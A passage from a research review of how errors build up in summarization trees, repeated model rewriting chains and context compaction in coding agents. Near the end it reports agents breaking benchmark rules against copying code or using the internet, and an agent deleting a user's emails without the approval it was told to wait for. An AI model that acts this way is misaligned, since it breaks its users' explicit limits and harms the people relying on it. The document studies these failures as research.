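Metropolitansky and Larson also traced errors in a different kind of system, GraphRAG, which answered 20 questions about 1,479 news articles. GraphRAG extracts entities (such as people and companies) and relationships from each chunk, groups related entities, and writes a report on each group. It then drafts partial answers from the reports and combines them. The group reports introduced 41% of the traced errors, more than any other step, and the final answer introduced 22%. Metropolitansky and Larson do not sort the errors by type, but one would expect false links to form in the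 reports, because that is where the model first has to write connected prose about a whole group of entities.

### How reliable the tracing is

The percentages for books are based on few claims. The researchers ran 13 versions of their method, and each version correctly flagged and located an average of 24 false claims. From the pooled results, they report a 95% interval of 42% to 53% for the share that entered at height 1. But different versions often traced the same claims, so the pooled results are not independent. With 24 independent claims, the interval would be about 28% to 65%. For the share that entered anywhere below the root, it would be about 47% to 82%, so even at the low end, nearly half of the errors had climbed the tree.

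People judged whether each claim was false, but a model labeled where the claim had entered the tree. The 13 versions produced similar distributions, which is only somewhat reassuring because they could share the same weaknesses.

One such weakness is that the checking model can repeat the summarizer's unsupported inference. In one final summary, a character called Charlie Brown was eager to reunite with "her husband Harry". According to the checking model's output, the evidence did not explicitly call Harry her husband, but her anticipation implied it. Metropolitansky and Larson disagreed, because people can look forward to seeing someone they aren't married to.

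Such leniency can make an error appear to start lower in the tree than it did. Suppose a leaf summary says that Charlie is eager to see Harry, and the merge above adds the marriage. If the checker accepts the leaf summary as support for the marriage but rejects the original passage, it will attribute the merge's error to the leaf. If the checker instead overlooks a supporting sentence, it can place the error too high. Nobody has measured how far these mistakes cancel out.

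### Errors that lead to other errors

No study has measured how often one false claim leads to others in summarization trees, but there is evidence from other multi-step systems.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) examines AI agents that search for information and write reports. It links two errors in a chain if the earlier error supports the later one or if the agent acted on the earlier error. More than 57% of the errors that started these chains in the Google and OpenAI agents occurred in the early stage of the work.

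Part of that pattern would appear even if early errors were no more likely than late ones to cause an error at each following step, because an error near the end has few steps left to affect. The links are also only possible dependencies between errors. A firmer test would be to correct the first error, rerun the remaining steps and see whether the later errors disappeared.

*MedBench v5* (2026) tests medical models over several turns while withholding, delaying or contradicting information. Across three models, these disruptions hardly changed the rate of new unsupported claims. They mainly made the models more likely to keep earlier unsupported claims and use them in later diagnoses. Contradictory evidence sometimes made the models more cautious but did not reliably stop old claims from spreading.

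Merging poses a similar test when one summary contains an error and another contains the correction. OpenAI's summary of the first Harry Potter book failed this test by repeating the lie about the car crash. The task can be even harder for a merge than for the medical models, because the leaf summary that covers the correction may have left it out.

### Giving the merge some of the source

Ou and Lapata, who let each merge see passages from the source, started from the premise that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations.

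Their own results give that premise limited support. They compared ordinary merging with summarizing the document in a single pass, using AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well the source supports a summary. With the smaller Llama 3.1 model, merging scored 4.9 points lower on novels and 6.4 points lower on court files. With the larger model, the differences were only 0.1 and 1.3 points.

The single reading was also a poor baseline. The model's context window held 128,000 tokens, while the novels averaged about 133,000 and the court files about 156,000. The program cut off whatever did not fit, so the model often never received the end. This lowers coverage but not necessarily measured support, because everything the summary says about the first part may be true. The comparison therefore doesn't show what merging adds or removes relative to a full reading.

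For the remedy, Ou and Lapata select passages in one of three ways:

- **Extraction:** a program trained for the purpose picks out the most important sentences.
- **Retrieval:** a keyword search uses the summary as its query and returns the best-matching passages of about 100 tokens each.
- **Citation:** the model cites numbered passages as it writes, and the program keeps those it cites most.

When the model is given the passages along with the summaries, rather than in place of them, it is instructed to take the gist from the summaries and use the passages only for proofreading.

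The results below are for the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters. PRISMA measures agreement with the reference by comparing the facts in a summary with those in one written by an expert. AlignScore measures support in the source. Higher is better on both.

| What each merge receives | Agreement with reference, court files | Agreement with reference, novels | Support in source, novels |
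| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Summaries only | 48.2 | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| Summaries and extracted sentences | 49.7 | 45.6 | 58.5 |
| Summaries and retrieved passages | 49.8 | 44.3 | 59.3 |
| Summaries and cited passages | 46.8 | 40.8 | 57.0 |
| Extracted sentences only | 42.7 | 23.5 | 59.7 |
| Retrieved passages only | 43.8 | 25.4 | 66.7 |
| Cited passages only | 40.6 | 21.8 | 78.4 |

Replacing the summaries with original text raised support in the source, in one case by more than 20 points, but sharply lowered agreement with the reference on novels. Original text takes more words than a summary to describe the same event, so fewer events fit into each merge. The resulting summaries focused on casual dialogue and descriptions of scenes. With the smaller model and retrieved passages, raising the input limit for each merge from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens increased agreement on novels only from 23.3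 to 27.9, still far below the 37.8 for ordinary merging.

The higher scores for support are also less impressive than they look. A summary built from source sentences tends to reuse their wording, so it is easy to match with the source. *LongNovel* warns that AlignScore often misses hallucinations in long texts because it can process only short stretches at a time. A summary can falsely connect two fragments that each match a passage in the source.

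One summary in the paper shows how a source sentence can mislead. The version of *Things We Hide from the Light* built only from extracted sentences says that Nash, the novel's hero, "posed a significant threat to women everywhere". The line probably comes from a joke that the model took literally because it lacked the surrounding conversation. The error survived and led to a second one in the summary's last paragraph, which mentions "the threats posed by Duncan Hugo and Nash Morgan" and so groups the hero with the criminal he is trying to catch.

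### More coverage or fewer errors

Keeping the summaries and adding extracted sentences gave the best agreement with the reference on novels. Most of the improvement came from including more of the expected content. PRISMA combines precision, the share of a summary's facts that the reference supports, with recall, the share of the reference's facts that the summary includes.

| Model and material | Precision, summaries only | Precision, with extracted sentences | Recall, summaries only | Recall, with extracted sentences |
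| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Smaller model, novels | 61.5 | 56.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |
| Larger model, novels | 59.4 | 57.2 | 32.7 | 37.9 |
| Smaller model, court files | 55.1 | 56.3 | 38.8 | 41.1 |
| Larger model, court files | 57.5 | 57.8 | 41.5 | 43.7 |

Recall rose in every case. Precision barely changed on court files and fell on novels. Precision also falls when a summary includes true details that the expert left out, so the lower scores don't prove that the summaries contained more false claims. But if proofreading against the source had removed many false claims, precision should have gone up.

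The best evidence for fewer errors comes from a single book, *Things We Hide from the Light*, whose summaries Ou and Lapata checked by hand, claim by claim.

| What each merge receives | Correct | Contradicted by the book | Not in the book |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Summaries and extracted sentences | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Summaries only | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Extracted sentences only | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

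The summary made from a single reading of the truncated novel scored 60.0%, about the same as ordinary merging. The summary built only from extracted sentences scored lowest, although such summaries had slightly higher AlignScore ratings on average than either alternative. This mismatch is another reason to distrust AlignScore.

Adding extracted sentences raised the share of correct claims by 13.6 percentage points, but the counts are small. The summary from ordinary merging had 26 correct claims out of 44, and the one with extracted sentences had 24 out of 33. If the two methods were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

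The summary made with extracted sentences has 9 wrong or unsupported claims, compared with 18 in the one made by ordinary merging, partly because it says less about the ending and adds remarks such as that love can overcome any obstacle. It leaves out some of the details that were easiest to get wrong, including Tate Dilton, the corrupt officer who shot Nash, and the heroine's captivity in a barn at the climax. The summary from ordinary merging describes both, with several mistakes.

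Source passages probably help when they contain the right information. But Ou and Lapata did not follow individual errors through their trees, so it is unclear whether the passages corrected old mistakes or prevented new ones. The passages also can't correct a mistake if the relevant one is missing. For example, a keyword search based on a summary that describes Ajor as Co-Tan's sister will probably return passages that mention both women. If their relationship isn't explained in any of those passages, a proofreader looking for contradictions will find nothing to correct.

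### Checking the finished summary

Another option is to check each claim after the tree is complete, when there is no longer any need to guess which details will matter. Metropolitansky and Larson's tracing program can also do this. On the 22 books, it did much better than older models that read each book in full and then judged the claims.

| Checker | Unsupported claims it caught | Flagged claims that were really unsupported |
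| --- | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, whole book | 18% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole book | 31% | 34% |
| Level-by-level tracing, lenient setting | 71% | 76% |
| Level-by-level tracing, strict setting | 87% | 44% |

The lenient setting keeps searching lower levels after failing to find support, while the strict setting rejects the claim at the first failure. Intermediate summaries can therefore be useful even when they contain errors, because they direct the checker to the part of the book where the evidence should be. The method works poorly when evidence is scattered. For example, it rejected a true claim that the stories of three women in the novel *Weyward* are interconnected, because the connections are subtle and spread throughout the book.

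Newer models are better at checking a summary against a long text in one reading. In *LongNovel*, DeepSeek-v4-flash had a balanced accuracy of 83% on texts of about 100,000 tokens and GPT-5.2-chat had 74%, where guessing would score 50%. These figures cannot be compared directly with the table because the models judged whether a whole summary contained a serious hallucination, not whether single claims were correct.

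Splitting up the check can make it less accurate. *LongNovel* also tried cutting each summary into short segments and comparing each one with the most similar part of the novel. A summary passed only if every segment did. At 100,000 tokens, GPT-5.2-chat scored about the same as before, at 75%, but the older DeepSeek-v3 fell from 67% to 50%. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek-v3's mistakes on individual segments accumulated, since each additional judgment was another chance to reject an accurate summary.

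## Repeated rewriting in controlled chains

Each merge in a summarization tree rewrites text, shortens it and combines it with other text, any of which could cause an error in the final summary. Researchers can separate these effects with a chain, in which a model processes one text, a fresh call processes the output, and so on, usually with the same instruction each time. No other source text is added, and researchers can compare the text with the original after every step. If the instruction asks for a copy or a translation, most of the shortening disappears too, which leaves mainly the effect of repeated rewriting.

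Psychologists have run such chains with people since Frederic Bartlett's work in 1932. According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), later models of the process predict that if each person sees only what the previous one passed on, the content drifts away from the evidence and towards what people already expect. A similar drift may have occurred when OpenAI's summary of *Romeo and Juliet* named Juliet as Romeo's love before he had met her.

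### Copying does little harm

A capable model can copy a text many times with little loss if copying is its only task. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed short briefs through six model calls. Each brief contained 12 invented facts, such as who was responsible for a task or when it was due. Each call had to pass on the complete brief in one of five formats, ranging from free prose to structured data. After six steps, a strong model retained at least 97.3% of the facts in every format. When instructed to keep names and numbers word for word, it kept them all. A model with 1.5 billion parameters retained between 61% and 82% of the facts, depending on the format.

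Incremental updating produced less coherent summaries than merging did, and one suspected cause was the number of rewrites. In this test, however, a strong model lost almost nothing over six rewrites. But the test was much easier than updating a summary of a novel, because the model never had to decide what to leave out.

Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. In the weak model's chains, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third step. Three steps later, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. The model could not correct it because nothing else in the brief revealed the right name. The wrong name did not measurably damage the other facts.

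### A hundred rounds of translation

Translation gives a model more freedom than copying does. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. The texts were 100 to 200 words long and came from book summaries, film scripts and recent news. They measured factual loss with FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and calculates the share that a reference supports. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the claims against the original text. The score detects false claims but not omissions, so a text that kept one true claim and dropped the rest would score perfectly.

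In one news story, a lorry driver has to pay a fine because slabs fell off his lorry and wrecked a car worth £50,000. Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated the story into Thai and back. After ten rounds, a bus is fined $50,000 because a large rock came loose from it. After 50 rounds, the bus receives $50,000 in compensation because a rock hit it, and there is also an explosion. After 100 rounds, the compensation goes to a small car.

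The explosion is invented, but the figure of 50,000 survives all 100 rounds and becomes linked to the wrong thing. Its meaning changes from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation, so a check that looked only for the number would miss the error.

The choice of language made a large difference. The table gives the average slope of the score for the news texts, and a more negative slope means faster loss.

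| Intermediate language | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Mistral (7 billion parameters) |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

These slopes can rank the chains, but they don't measure the loss in a typical round, because a score that starts near 1 cannot fall by 0.038 a hundred times. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that languages with little training data distort a text more. Similarity to English probably also reduces distortion, but the alphabet alone does not explain the ranking, because Vietnamese uses Latin letters and Mistral did worse with it than with Chinese.

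Chains with several languages and models lost nearly all of the original's content within ten rounds. With French, Thai, Chinese and German in every round, the original supported 5.4% of the claims after ten rounds and 4% after 100. With just French and Thai, the figures were 6.3% and 4%. Mohamed and colleagues take the faster early decline as a sign that complexity speeds up distortion. However, a round with four intermediate languages contains five translations and a round with two contains three, so by round ten the first chain had gone through 50 translations and the second 30. The extra translations could explain the whole difference.

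Mixing models had no consistent effect. When Llama and Mistral took random turns translating through Thai, the text lost accuracy more slowly than with Mistral alone but faster than with Llama alone.

Lower temperature and stricter prompts both slowed the distortion. At a temperature near zero, which leaves almost no randomness in the choice of words, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. The stricter prompts told the model not to add, omit or change anything. The temperature result comes from only 30 news texts that Llama translated through French, and the prompts were compared on the same small scale.

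Accuracy also fell without translation. In a smaller test, models rephrased 30 news texts 100 times with instructions to preserve the full meaning, and accuracy was still falling at the end.

### Sudden failures in stronger models

Mohamed and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models, including some of the strongest available in early 2026, on a harder kind of rewriting. Each model edited a document and then had to undo the edit, so a perfect model would return the original document. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merged the files back into date order.

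After ten such round trips, or 20 model calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents scored 80.9% for similarity to the original, Claude Opus 4.6's 73.1% and GPT-5.4's 71.5%. Longer documents degraded more, with GPT-5.4 scoring 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. In chains of 100 calls, the decline slowed but did not stop.

Individual documents mostly degraded in sudden drops, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. Laban and colleagues counted a failure as critical if a single round trip lowered the score by at least ten points. About 55% of GPT-5.4's chains had at least one such failure within 20 calls, and these failures accounted for 81% of its total loss. The model's average loss per step is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen to a particular document.

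When weaker models damaged content, they mostly deleted it, while the strongest mostly kept it but got it wrong. In a summary, a wrong statement may be harder to notice than a gap. Splitting, merging and categorizing content were also harder than local edits, which suggests that merging summaries may be error-prone too. However, these tasks required exact reconstruction, which summarization does not.

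### What texts drift towards

A text can change in a consistent direction even if each rewrite looks harmless. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) measured this with six models in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They started from 20 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments, and ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination of text, model and instruction. The three instructions were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write something new inspired by it, and to continue it.

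They tracked four properties: toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each one, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value after 50 steps from the value at the start:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

If *s* is between 0 and 1, texts with different starting values end up closer together. They move towards the value that the formula leaves unchanged, *I*/(1 − *s*), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. Its strength is 1 − *s*. Suppose *I* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.4, so the attractor is at 0.5 and its strength is 0.6. A text that starts at 1 then ends at 0.7, and one that starts at 0 ends at 0.3. At a strength of 1, every text would end at the same value.

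Toxicity had the strongest attractor and quickly fell to almost zero. Positivity changed little when models rephrased texts, but rose under the looser instructions. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them.

The instruction strongly affected attraction, which was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they wrote something inspired by it, and weakest when they rephrased it. These tasks differ in more than the freedom they allow, so the researchers also asked Llama 3 8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom again led to stronger attraction for every property except length.

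One starting text is an angry message in which a Vietnam veteran tells someone they are no friend of his. After 50 continuations by GPT-3.5, it had become a tribute to a dead friend, full of laughter and light. After 50 rephrasings, the accusation of arrogance remained, but the insults the veteran had quoted were gone. The opening had also changed from denying a friendship to "I need to end our friendship", which implies that there was one.

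None of the four properties measures accuracy, so the change to the friendship would not count as an error in this study. The results do show that checking one step is not enough. On one starting text, Mistral's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first step but considerably more toxic after nine. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated paraphrases tend to fall into stable cycles instead of producing ever more varied wording.

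### Passing on the important parts

An instruction to pass on what matters falls between rewriting and summarizing. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash a 195-word news article about plans to renovate three libraries. At each step, the model had to share "the important parts" with the next call, with no length limit. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps and tracked 26 details.

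On average, 8.8 details (34%) remained at the end. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the number levelled off at about nine. If every detail had had the same constant risk of being lost, about 21 would have remained after 20 steps. Some details were evidently much more likely to be lost than others, and the text was fairly stable once those were gone.

Names of people and places and the overall cost tended to survive, while survey percentages, quotations and hedges disappeared quickly. In a related test, texts that started with different degrees of certainty converged on moderate confidence. Readers found the final versions more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts. The counts of details come from a single short article, so other kinds of detail may survive best in a novel or a court file.

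Asking the model to write the last version for a human reader recovered none of the lost information, as one would expect, since the model no longer had the source.

### Compressing facts and constraints

When the text must also get shorter at each step of a chain, compression as well as repetition can cause loss. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested both a single heavy compression and several in a row.

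In the single compression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced 2,000 facts about invented drug compounds from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, a compression ratio of 36.7. When asked 20 questions about randomly chosen facts, the model answered 40% correctly and said it lacked the information for the other 60%, without inventing any answers.

With only 20 questions from one run, the true share of correct answers could be from about 22% to 61%, and the true share of invented ones could be as high as 14%. A larger problem is that the 40% score is hard to reconcile with the summary's length. If it held for all 2,000 facts, the summary would contain 800 of them in under four characters each, which is too few to state a compound, a target and a measured value. Only about 54 facts would fit at their original length. The result is therefore poor evidence of how much a summary can retain.

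The other test is closer to how people use AI agents. Zahn and Chana scattered 20 project constraints through a conversation of 88 turns and about 23,000 characters. Each constraint appeared once and differed from the usual choice, such as a limit of seven retries instead of three. The model summarized the conversation, more work followed, and the model summarized again. The table shows averages over five runs. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

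| Round | Total compression ratio | Constraints kept | Kept from the round before | Added compression |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 9 | 91% | 91% | 9 |
| 2 | 17 | 62% | 68% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 31 | 46% | 74% | 1.8 |

The first round shortened the text the most and did the least damage. Its loss of nine percentage points came entirely from constraints that were partly preserved, whereas 37% of constraints were missing completely by the end of the second round. The difference between 68% and 74% is too small to show that the rate of loss was falling.

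The available space shrank with each round, so the result doesn't show that summarizing a summary is more harmful than summarizing a conversation. If the ratios refer to the original conversation, the three summaries had about 2,600, 1,350 and 740 characters. Twenty short constraints fit easily into the first and barely, if at all, into the last, and the later summaries also had to cover the new work. Compressing the conversation once, directly to 740 characters, and counting the surviving constraints would isolate the effect of repetition. If about 46% survived, the extra rounds would have caused no additional loss.

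Zahn and Chana report that after losing a constraint, the model confidently continued with the usual defaults. In the test with drug compounds, its answers acknowledged the missing information. A missing measurement is obvious when the question is about that measurement, but nothing in a request to write code indicates that retries once had a special limit. However, their main results measure how many constraints were lost, not how often the model violated them.

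They also compared four models on single compressions of the drug facts. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Compression ratio | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus | GPT-5.4 |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 (no compression) | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| 10 | 0% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

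Sonnet 4.5 answered no questions correctly at compression ratios of 5 to 20, but answered 40% correctly at 36.7. GPT-5.4 also did better at a ratio of 5 than at 2, even though it had less space for its summary. These reversals suggest that the results depend heavily on how a model happens to format its summary.

Zahn and Chana conclude that the loss comes from storing facts as prose, not from any particular model. Some loss is unavoidable at high compression ratios. At a ratio of 2, most of it looks avoidable, because the facts follow a fixed sentence pattern and a model could halve their length by listing them in a table. The gap between Opus at 80% and GPT-5.4 at 0% also shows that the choice of summary matters a lot.

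The researchers propose a rival method, Knowledge Objects, that stores each fact as a separate database record a model can look up. It scored 100% in all of these compression tests, which shows the value of keeping the facts, but the database did not have to compress anything.

### From a chain to a tree

Drift over 50 or 100 steps matters less for a tree, where a passage typically goes through only three or four nodes. The early steps are more relevant, and drift is often fastest there. The news article lost most of its details in the first 20 steps, and the translations through several languages were almost entirely wrong by the tenth round. Summarizing allows more freedom than translating because it requires choosing what to keep, so the pull towards familiar content is probably stronger in a tree than in a chain of copies.

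Incremental updating is closer to a long chain, but it takes in new text at every step. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, models kept a running summary through 50 sessions and lost between 22% and 88% of the planted facts. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 60%, compared with 22% for the older Haiku 4.5, so newer models do not always retain more in this task. These losses combine the effects of rewriting, limited space and competition from new material.

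Of these findings, those about space apply most directly to trees, since every merge has a length limit. But a merge also brings in sibling summaries, which none of the chains contain. Siblings can crowd a fact out, preserve it by repeating it, or supply material for a false link. They can also contain the correct name when one summary has it wrong. Zeng's chains had no second source that could reveal that the name was false, so their high persistence rates may overstate how often an error would survive a merge. A chain cannot show which of these effects is strongest, but researchers could test this by taking a summary that survives repeated rewriting intact and adding sibling summaries one at a time.

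## Repeated compaction in coding agents

A coding agent calls a language model in a loop. The model requests an action, such as reading a file or running a test, then a program carries it out and adds the result to the context window. An agent that repeatedly compacts this window is doing incremental updating, since each summary condenses the previous summary and the work done since. But unlike a model summarizing a book chunk by chunk, the agent can also consult the original files, which compaction doesn't change.

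### Summaries of summaries in daily use

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex investigated complaints that it had become worse. The team found that a growing share of sessions used compaction, and its tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. Tibo gives no figures and does not say whether the tests separated the effect of compaction from that of longer tasks.

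The team changed Codex to avoid recursive summaries and added a warning for users: "Long conversations and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate." The change apparently did not end the practice. Tirmazi and colleagues examined a later version and write that each compaction in Codex builds on the previous summary, as it does in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Cursor.

These agents often keep the full history on disk, so in principle they could write every summary from the original. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens of history into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes to generate. A 3,000-token summary would take under a minute to write, but reading the history would still cost $8. If a session runs long enough, its history also outgrows the context window, so no single call can read all of it.

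### Benchmark scores often hold up

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested repeated compaction with four models inside one agent framework, OpenCode. They used parts of three benchmarks with tasks long enough to fill a context window:

- **PaperBench:** the agent reproduces a machine-learning paper from scratch (three papers).
- **ProgramBench:** the agent rebuilds a command-line program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read (two programs).
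- **PostTrainBench:** the agent has ten hours on one GPU to improve a small language model (two models, each with three target tests).

The tested compaction thresholds (the number of tokens at which the agent compacts) ranged from 160,000 to 380,000. A low threshold forces many more compactions.

| Model | Context window | Compactions per run, lowest threshold | Compactions per run, highest threshold |
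| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 400,000 | 27.7 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,050,000 | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Gemini compacted too rarely to reveal much. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same at every compaction threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above, where it matched the other models. Its ProgramBench scores changed little, and the PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion.

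GPT-5.4 provides the best evidence that an agent can tolerate repeated summarizing, because its scores did not fall even in runs with 16 or more compactions. GPT-5.3-Codex's scores declined from about eight compactions onward. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, or that models with million-token windows may have had more training in continuing after a compaction. The samples are small, since each PaperBench score at one threshold comes from about six runs, two for each of three papers.

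They also compared five ways of compacting at the lowest threshold. In the default method, the model doing the task summarizes its own history. Each of the other four changes one thing, and none beat the default on any benchmark by more than the margin of error. The table gives PaperBench scores, and "similar" means close to the default. None of the changes noticeably affected Claude Opus 4.6.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
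| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Default summary | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Delete older tool results as the agent works | Similar | Similar |
| Save the full history to a file as well | Similar | 0.24 |
| Remove older reasoning before summarizing | 0.43 | Similar |
| Have a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Saving the history to a file and including its location in the summary makes compaction lossless in principle, but it brought no improvement. Either the lost details did not matter for the score, or the agent did not look them up, having little reason to search for what it had forgotten.

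### Rules disappear from the summaries

The prompt for each ProgramBench task includes three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program's code or binary, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. OpenCode's compaction replaces the prompt along with everything else, so a rule remains in context only if the summary restates it. Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check every summary for each rule.

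| Compaction | Rules missing, out of 3 |
| --- | ---: |
| 1st | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.41 |
| 30th | 2.65 |

The summary instructions explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The figures slightly understate the loss. When one of the researchers checked 110 summaries by hand, most disagreements were over rules that Sonnet 5 had marked as present and the researcher marked as missing.

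On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The models that lost the most rules also compacted the most, which makes the table above harder to interpret. Opus contributes to the early rows but hardly to the late ones, so the average number of missing rules would rise with each compaction even if no model got worse.

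The mix of models probably does not explain the whole rise. If every model had lost rules at a constant rate and each had written a third of the first summaries, those summaries would have lacked about 1.67 rules on average, well above the actual 0.92. Constant rates could produce that lower figure only if Opus had written at least two thirds of the first summaries, which is unlikely because each model attempted the same tasks. At least one of the GPT models therefore probably lost more rules as its runs went on, although the first summaries from both already lacked more than one rule on average. The later part of the rise is weaker evidence, since few runs reached 30 compactions and most of those probably used GPT-5.3-Codex.

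The loss was also much slower after the first compaction. The first summaries kept 69% of the rules, and from then to the tenth compaction, each summary kept about 93% of the rules in the one before. The changing mix of models makes even that 93% an underestimate. At a constant 69%, under 3% of the rules would have been left by the tenth summary, but 36% were. The news article in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains also lost most of its detail early. A rule that the model has already written into one summary is easier to carry into the next than a rule in a prompt hundreds of thousands of tokens back.

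### What users lose

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real Claude Code sessions that included at least one compaction. A model extracted 269 constraints users had stated before a compaction, and another model call judged whether the next summary preserved each one. The summaries dropped 19% of the constraints, or 24.5% according to a second judge.

| Type of constraint | Example | Dropped |
| --- | --- | ---: |
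| Feature requirement | Warn the user under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Leave a certain file alone | 36.8% |

The percentages for individual types are based on small samples, with 39 process instructions in all, but the gap between the first row and the other two is large. The second judge found the same gap.

Salle and colleagues connect this to what an agent can recover. An agent that forgets a feature requirement may find it in the code, since the requirement describes the product, but an instruction to pause for review isn't recorded in any file. They think this is why benchmark scores hold up, since a benchmark's goal stays fixed, no user adds instructions halfway through, and the work is on disk.

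Recoverability explains why some losses do little harm, but it doesn't directly explain why the summaries drop one kind of constraint more than another, since a summarizer doesn't necessarily know what the agent can look up later. They also suggest that a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without knowing what it must not do. This explanation fits better. The judging may also widen the gap, because a constraint counted as preserved if the summary clearly implied it, and a list of completed features implies many of the requirements behind them.

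### Whether agents break the rules they forget

A rule missing from the summary does no harm if the agent never has a chance to break it. Salle and colleagues looked for the first violation in each ProgramBench run where the agent cheated, and checked whether the latest summary still contained the rule. The table omits one run per model because they could not tell whether it did.

| Model | Before any compaction | After, rule in summary | After, rule missing |
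| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 | 3 | 6 |

According to the paper's main text, cheating began before the first compaction, but the appendix shows this only for Opus. When the GPT models broke a rule, they nearly always did so after the first compaction, and usually after a summary had dropped the rule.

This timing would be common even if forgetting had no effect, because the GPT models' summaries lacked most rules most of the time. A better test compares how often agents broke a rule after summaries with and without it. In runs with no violation before the first compaction, agents broke 0.6% of the rules missing from a summary before the next compaction, compared with 0.3% of the rules still present. All 26 violations were of the internet rule. The preceding summary lacked that rule in 23 cases (88%), but 79% of all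 summaries lacked it, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

In the Claude Code sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that later became relevant (29%), compared with 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). Again, chance could explain the difference.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer link in a scenario where the rule was bound to matter. The scenario is based on a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. The user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete but says "don't act until I tell you to." The agent, running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, compacts its history at 100,000 tokens and then receives a short message such as "continue."

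Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions afterwards. The constraint was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30. In total, 75 summaries lacked the constraint. The agent deleted emails in 37% of those sessions and in 8% of the sessions where the summary kept it. The sessions are not fully independent, because they came from 20 random seeds, each run with five wordings of the final message.

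Restating the constraint after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have persisted because summaries misstated the task as well as omitting the constraint. One summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions.

### How much the files restore

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly test recovery from files. They collected 200 web search, software repair and office tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted one successful run of each task 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through and had each of 12 models compress the history to a tenth of its length. A fixed agent then continued from the same point using each summary.

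For the search and software tasks, they also restarted the agent with only the original task and no history. In the software tasks, the agent started from either the original files or the files as edited up to the interruption. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, and the rows with a summary are averages over the 12 summarizers.

| What the agent receives | Interrupted at 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
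| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Software, original files, no history | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |
| Software, edited files, no history | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Software, edited files and a summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
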